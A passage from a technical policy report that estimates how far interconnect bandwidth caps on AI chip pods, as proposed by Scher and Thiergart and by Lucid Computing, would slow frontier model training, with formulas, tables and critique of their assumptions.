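| Reinforcement learning, full refresh every ten minutes | Weights | 1.35 GB per second | A capable model |
| Reinforcement learning, changed weights only | Changed weights | 10 MB per second | A capable model |
| LoRA at rank 16, exchange at every step | Gradients of the added weights | 380 MB per second | A pre-trained model |
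| Synthetic data | Text | 17 KB per second | A capable model to write the data |
| Merged experts, one exchange after 100 days | Finished weights | 94 KB per second | Normally a shared pre-trained model |
| Evolution strategies, 1,000 trials | Seeds and scores | 12 KB per update | Random weights in principle |

Reinforcement learning and LoRA improve a pre-trained model. A model with random weights almost never completes a task, so reinforcement learning would have almost no successes to reinforce, and LoRA's small changes cannot make up for fixed weights that were never trained. Synthetic data can train a new model from random weights, but it requires a capable teacher model, and a student of frontier size would still exchange gradients between pods. Separately trained experts could also start from random weights, but each could use only the computation its own pod provides. Only evolution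 strategies could in principle replace gradient exchange throughout the training of a new frontier model, and the amount of computation they require may be prohibitive.

The effect of an interconnect limit therefore depends as much on the model a developer starts from as on the traffic that training generates. A limit could still obstruct the pre-training of a base model larger than any that exists when an agreement begins. It would do much less to prevent improvements to models whose weights a developer already holds, and Composer 2 is evidence that those improvements can be large.

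## How far a bandwidth limit would slow training

An interconnect limit is most useful against the pre-training of a large new base model. Two published designs include estimates, calculated rather than measured, of how much it would slow such a run. Scher and Thiergart suggest a cap of 1 megabit per second on each pod, which would make low-communication training of a model like Llama 3.1 405B take about 100 times as long. In August 2026, Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposed a cap 1,000 times higher, together with restrictions on memory and on where requests go. It estimates that training would take at least 350 times as long, but only for models much larger than the pods are built to serve.

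### A cap of 1 megabit per second

Scher and Thiergart start from the 131 GB per second that ordinary gradient exchange requires and allow for two improvements. They assume that replicas exchange updates 100 times less often and that each update is 100 times smaller. A pod would then send 8.12 GB every 620 seconds instead of 812 GB every 6.2 seconds:

Traffic, each way = 8.12 GB ÷ 620 seconds = 13.1 MB per second

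This is about 150 times the 85 KB per second that they estimate for text inference. They place the cap between the two, at 125 KB per second (1 megabit per second) in each direction. Inference then has about half as much again as it needs, and training has about a hundredth. Because they assume that chips keep computing while updates travel, the slower of the two processes sets the pace:

Slowdown = traffic needed ÷ traffic allowed = 13.1 MB ÷ 125 KB = about 105

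Each exchange would take 18 hours, while the computing would take about ten minutes. At the speed Meta achieved, pre-training Llama 3.1 405B takes about 67 days without interruptions, but under the cap it would take about 19 years (original calculations).

In an ordinary cluster, communication takes up only a small part of the running time, so cutting traffic further saves little. Under the cap, it would take up more than 99%, and any method that halved the traffic would nearly halve the length of the run. The estimated slowdown is therefore only as reliable as the assumed 10,000-fold reduction.

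The inference estimate allows 17 bits per token, but Scher and Thiergart think compression could bring text below one bit per token. The pod would then need less than 5 KB per second, so the cap could be lower.

### Multiplying results from separate experiments

The two factors of 100 come from different kinds of experiment. The factor for less frequent communication comes from DiLoCo runs on models with 150 million and 1.1 billion weights. The factor for smaller updates comes from CocktailSGD, which compressed gradients 117-fold, but in fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart multiply the two and call the adjustment "rough and a large source of error".

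The SparseLoCo tests showed that compressing exchanges and making them less often each make the other harder to achieve. A hundredfold compression leaves 0.16 bits per weight, which SparseLoCo reaches by sending about 1.6% of values (original calculation). Sarfi and colleagues tested that setting on a model with 512 million weights and exchanges every 50 steps, a total reduction of about 5,000-fold. The loss was 2.89 with eight replicas and 3.00 with 32, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training. Sending four times as many values lowered these losses to 2.79 and 2.88. Scher and Thiergart's example has 128 replicas and exchanges half as often, so it would be harder still for a model of this size.

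Larger models seem to tolerate larger cuts in traffic. The Covenant-72B run sent the same share of values every 30 steps, which reduced outgoing traffic about 2,200-fold. *Covenant-72B* reports that the 12-bit labels marking each value's position could in theory shrink to about 7.4 bits. Labels that short would have raised the reduction to about 3,300-fold (original calculation), still only a third of the reduction Scher and Thiergart assume.

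Sending the combined update back to the replicas is another difficulty. Scher and Thiergart assume that an outside server averages the updates and returns a message as small as the ones it received. If 128 replicas each chose 1.6% of values independently, their combined update would cover about 87% of the model (original calculation). In practice the choices would overlap more, but the server would probably still have to compress the average again, losing more information.

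Overestimating compression is safer than underestimating it when setting a cap. With only the 2,200-fold reduction in the Covenant-72B run, the same cap would slow Llama's training about 480-fold instead of 105-fold. However, the allowance for compression covers only the methods Scher and Thiergart knew about in 2024, and they say the cap might have to change as methods improve.

### What a hundredfold slowdown leaves

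A single pod, which would exchange no data with other pods, would need about 23 years to train the model, compared with 19 years for all 128 pods under the cap (original calculation). The cap would therefore remove nearly all the benefit of combining pods.

Adding more pods would not help unless the total batch also grew, because each exchange would still take 18 hours. The developer also could not easily wait longer between exchanges. To keep the chips busy, the pods would have to train separately for about 10,500 steps at a time, and DiLoCo already lost some quality at 1,000.

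The estimate is less secure for a model that spans several pods. In Scher and Thiergart's example of a deep, narrow model spread over 128 pods, the speed comes from dividing the cap by the size of each token's activations:

Speed at the cap = 125,000 bytes per second ÷ (5,000 × 2 bytes) = 12.5 tokens per second

Even if compression cut traffic a hundredfold, the pipeline would process only 1,250 tokens per second, about 1/2,000 of the rate Meta's cluster reached with Llama. But the model in this example is 128 times as deep as Llama, so it would run slowly even on fast links. If each pod held as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B, the pipeline would process about 21,000 tokens per second without any cap. The cap itself would therefore slow training about 17-fold with the compression and 1,700-fold without it (original calculations).

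Avraham and colleagues compressed activations about a hundredfold when they trained Pluralis-8B, but that model had only 8.6 billion weights. This estimate depends less on any refinement of DiLoCo than on whether such compression works in a model thousands of times larger.

### Loading a model through the cap

Loading Llama 3.1 405B under the cap would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would open a fast link about every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, the link would load the model in about 16 seconds, but in that time it would carry nearly 40 times as much data as the cap permits over the next 48 hours (original calculation).

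If the fast link worked in both directions, replicas could use it for a complete exchange of updates, but only once per window, after about 28,000 training steps. That is too rarely to restore normal training. A link that only let data in would prevent that exchange while barely affecting an operator who only wants to load a model.

The cap also has to cover every route out of the pod, including wireless ones. Since a few hundred megabits per second could be enough for distributed training, Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing pods in Faraday cages, metal screens that block radio signals. They expect that engineers can solve these security problems, and they estimate that the whole mechanism is less than two years from use.

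### Lucid Computing's design

Lucid Computing has the narrower aim of stopping developers from training a new model at least ten times larger than today's frontier models. Under its design, operators would first group their machines into pods with just enough memory to serve the largest permitted model.

In its example, a pod is one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The permitted model is a mixture of experts with 6 trillion weights, the company's estimate for Anthropic's Fable. At 8 bits per weight, the model fills 6 TB of the rack's 13.5 TB of chip memory and leaves the rest for the KV cache and activations.

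Training takes far more memory because the chips must also store gradients and the optimizer's state. Lucid Computing estimates that training a model with 60 trillion weights would take 480 TB with compact number formats and 960 TB with conventional ones. Training a single copy would fill the chip memory of 36 to 71 racks, so its activations would have to cross the restricted links at every step. DiLoCo does not solve this problem because it reduces traffic between replicas, not within each replica.

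A device on each rack's outside link would limit traffic to 1 gigabit per second (125 MB per second) in each direction, averaged over a minute. Lucid Computing derives this cap from the busiest permitted use. A rack could read at most about 450,000 tokens per second, or 1.8 MB of plain text. Encryption, message headers and repeated transmissions might triple that. Requests with many images could need 30 to 60 MB per second, which is at most about half the cap.

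Finally, a router would send each request to a randomly chosen pod in a group of at least 100, and pods could not contact one another directly. A developer who split a model across racks could not choose which rack received each set of activations, so most sets would go to racks that could not use them.

Random routing would also burden honest operators. The next message in a conversation would usually reach a different pod, which would have to process the whole conversation again, so a service like DeepSeek's could lose most of the benefit of its stored caches.

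The restrictions would hamper AI agents more. Pods could no longer search the web or run code themselves, so software outside the pod would carry out each action and submit the result as a new request. Each request could go to a different pod, which would have to reread the agent's entire history. Lucid Computing calls the ban on tools inside pods its most burdensome requirement for developers, and says the effect of random routing on performance needs more research.

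### The slowdown formula

The company's formula compares the activations that training would send with the amount that could reach the right racks:

Slowdown = (tokens per second × crossings per token × bytes per crossing) ÷ (useful share of deliveries × cap)

Without restrictions, each rack would contribute about 12,000 tokens per second to training the 60-trillion-weight model. Suppose one copy of the model occupies 16 racks. Activations cross 15 boundaries on the way forward, and gradients cross the same 15 on the way back, for a total of 30 crossings. Each crossing carries about 32 KB. Only about one delivery in 16 reaches a rack with the layers that come next:

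Slowdown = (12,000 × 30 × 32 KB) ÷ (1/16 × 125 MB) = about 1,500

A copy fits into 16 racks only if the developer also uses the slower memory attached to each rack's ordinary processors. With chip memory alone, it needs 36 racks, which increases the number of crossings and reduces the chance that a delivery is useful.

| Memory used for training | Racks per copy | Slowdown without compression | Slowdown with activations compressed fourfold |
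|---|---|---|---|
| Chip memory only | 36 | about 7,800 | about 1,960 |
| Chip memory and slower memory | 16 | about 1,500 | about 370 |

Lucid Computing rounds the lowest value down to a floor of about 350 and gives central estimates of 1,000 to 10,000. The company estimates that training would slow by a total factor of 10,000 to 100,000 if it also exchanged gradients at every step.

The company applies these figures to a training run of about 10²⁷ operations, which 440 unrestricted racks could finish in three months. Slowed by a factor of about 370, 10,000 racks would need about four years. The company estimates that this would cost $50 billion to $100 billion, at $2 to $4 per chip-hour.

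### How firm the estimates are

Lucid Computing says that nobody has yet built the design or tried to defeat it, and that its engineers are working on a prototype for such tests. An AI research tool, which the company identifies as "Claude/Fable Deep Research", generated the appendix with the estimates. Although its title includes the words "Empirical Analysis", the appendix contains no measurements of its own.

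The main results follow from the stated assumptions, but one supporting figure does not. The appendix gives about 2 MB per token for DiLoCo's occasional exchanges and treats this as negligible beside the activations, although its own formula gives only about 1 MB per token for activations across 16 racks. Its assumptions about batch size and exchange frequency imply about 150 KB per token for sending the updates (original calculation). The floor excludes this traffic, so the mistake does not lower it, but an independent review might find errors that do.

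Lucid Computing also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists location verification and power telemetry among the verification products the company is developing. This is another reason to want outside tests, though not a reason to dismiss the design, since anyone can check its formula.

The weakest assumption behind the 350-fold floor is how far activations can be compressed. The appendix assumes fourfold compression. With eightfold compression and an unusually narrow model, the slowdown would be about 140-fold, though the appendix describes both as unproven at this scale. If the hundredfold compression in Pluralis-8B worked on a model about 7,000 times larger, the slowdown would be about 15-fold (original calculation). The 350-fold figure is therefore a conservative estimate for particular methods, not a proven minimum.

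Some assumptions favour the developer. The calculation gives the 60-trillion-weight model the same width as Llama 3.1 405B, although a model that large would probably be wider and send more data. It also ignores hardware failures and idle time in the pipeline.

Lucid Computing warns that an operator might remove the routing penalty by choosing which pods each router serves, which would leave about a 25-fold slowdown with compressed activations. It recommends that auditors assign pods to routers and periodically reassign them at random. The rules would also have to limit storage inside each pod, because a pod that can hold more of the model needs fewer crossings.

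### Two caps a thousandfold apart

Lucid Computing's cap is higher partly because it assumes a pod can read about 20 times as many bytes of text, based on newer chips, a sparse model and four bytes per token instead of about two. The remaining factor of nearly 50 comes from its allowances for message overhead, images and spare capacity (original calculations). The gap is smaller relative to computing power, because one rack in Lucid Computing's estimate performs nearly six times as many operations per second as Scher and Thiergart's pod.

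Scher and Thiergart's cap would be too low for such a rack, where plain text alone could need 14 times as much bandwidth. About 100 megabits per second would be enough for a text-only rack, since that is twice its estimated need, including overhead. This limit would make all of Lucid Computing's slowdown estimates ten times larger, but the operator would have to handle images elsewhere.

On bandwidth alone, the looser cap would do little to slow low-communication training. The adjusted Llama run needs 13.1 MB per second, so Scher and Thiergart's cap would slow it 105-fold and a cap of 1 gigabit per second would not slow it at all. The link speeds stated in *Covenant-72B* are all well below the limit Lucid Computing would set for a rack. Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that large training runs over internet-grade links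 are feasible, though at higher cost.

The looser cap therefore depends on limited memory and random routing to slow training. Limited memory forces a very large model to span many racks, so activations must cross the capped links. In the 370-fold case, bandwidth contributes a factor of about 24 and random routing a factor of about 16.

### Models that fit in one pod

Neither design restricts training inside a single pod. By Lucid Computing's memory estimates, Scher and Thiergart's pod of 128 H100s could hold the training state of a model with about 0.6 to 1.3 trillion weights. A GB200 rack could do the same for a model with 0.8 to 1.7 trillion weights using only its chip memory, or up to 3.8 trillion if it also used its slower memory (original calculations, which leave no room for activations).

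A pod can also do a great deal of computation if it runs for long enough. In a year, the H100 pod could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The GB200 rack could perform about 9 × 10²⁴, nearly three times DeepSeek's total and about a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B (original calculations). A bandwidth limit also wouldn't restrict fine-tuning or reinforcement learning within one pod.

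Lucid Computing leaves these cases to a second phase, in which a verifier would recompute samples of the work. It claims that its cap and router would meanwhile prevent developers from training such models efficiently across many pods, but its formula does not support this. When every pod holds a whole replica, no activations have to cross between pods, and any pod can use any update it receives, so random routing wastes much less. With Scher and Thiergart's assumed 10,000-fold reduction and 131,072 tokens per step, a dense model would need about 73 MB per second on each rack, within the cap (original calculation).

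The tighter cap covers this case much better because it would slow low-communication training between pods even when each pod holds a full replica. Scher and Thiergart still worry that better algorithms could reduce the computation a dangerous model requires until one pod is enough to train it.

### How the slowdown changes with the assumptions

For a dense model that fits in one pod, size has no direct effect on the training slowdown, because the number of weights cancels out of the traffic formula. Size does affect inference, because a smaller model processes text faster. A 70-billion-weight model on 128 H100s would need about 490 KB per second for inference, almost four times what Scher and Thiergart's cap allows (original calculation, scaled up from their 85 KB per second for Llama 3.1 405B).

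A larger batch reduces the slowdown, but at the critical batch size estimated earlier, 36 million tokens, a run with 128 pods would have only about 280,000 tokens per pod. If the model spans several pods, batch size does not affect the slowdown.

The table applies the formulas to both cases. The calculations are original, except for the figures already attributed to the two designs. The Llama rows assume pods of 128 H100s and 131,072 tokens per pod per step unless stated otherwise. The rows for larger models assume GB200 racks with all their fast memory in use, and apply Lucid Computing's formula. For those racks, the 1-megabit column is included only for comparison, because that cap would also obstruct text inference. "None" means that training traffic fits under the cap.

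| Training run | Slowdown at 1 megabit per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, full exchange at every step | about 1 million | about 10,500 | about 1,050 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, traffic reduced 2,200-fold | about 480 | about 5 | None |
| Llama 3.1 405B, traffic reduced 10,000-fold | about 105 | Almost none | None |
| Same reduction, dense model with 70 billion weights | about 105 | Almost none | None |
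| Same reduction, sparse model shaped like DeepSeek-V3 | about 1,900 | about 19 | about 2 |
| Same reduction, Llama with 280,000 tokens per pod | about 49 | None | None |
| Llama 3.1 405B, traffic reduced 100,000-fold | about 10 | None | None |
| 60 trillion weights, activations uncompressed | about 1.5 million | about 15,000 | about 1,500 |
| 60 trillion weights, activations compressed fourfold | about 370,000 | about 3,700 | about 370 |
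| Same, without the routing penalty | about 24,000 | about 240 | about 24 |
| 60 trillion weights, activations compressed 100-fold | about 15,000 | about 150 | about 15 |
| 12 trillion weights, activations compressed fourfold | about 74,000 | about 740 | about 74 |
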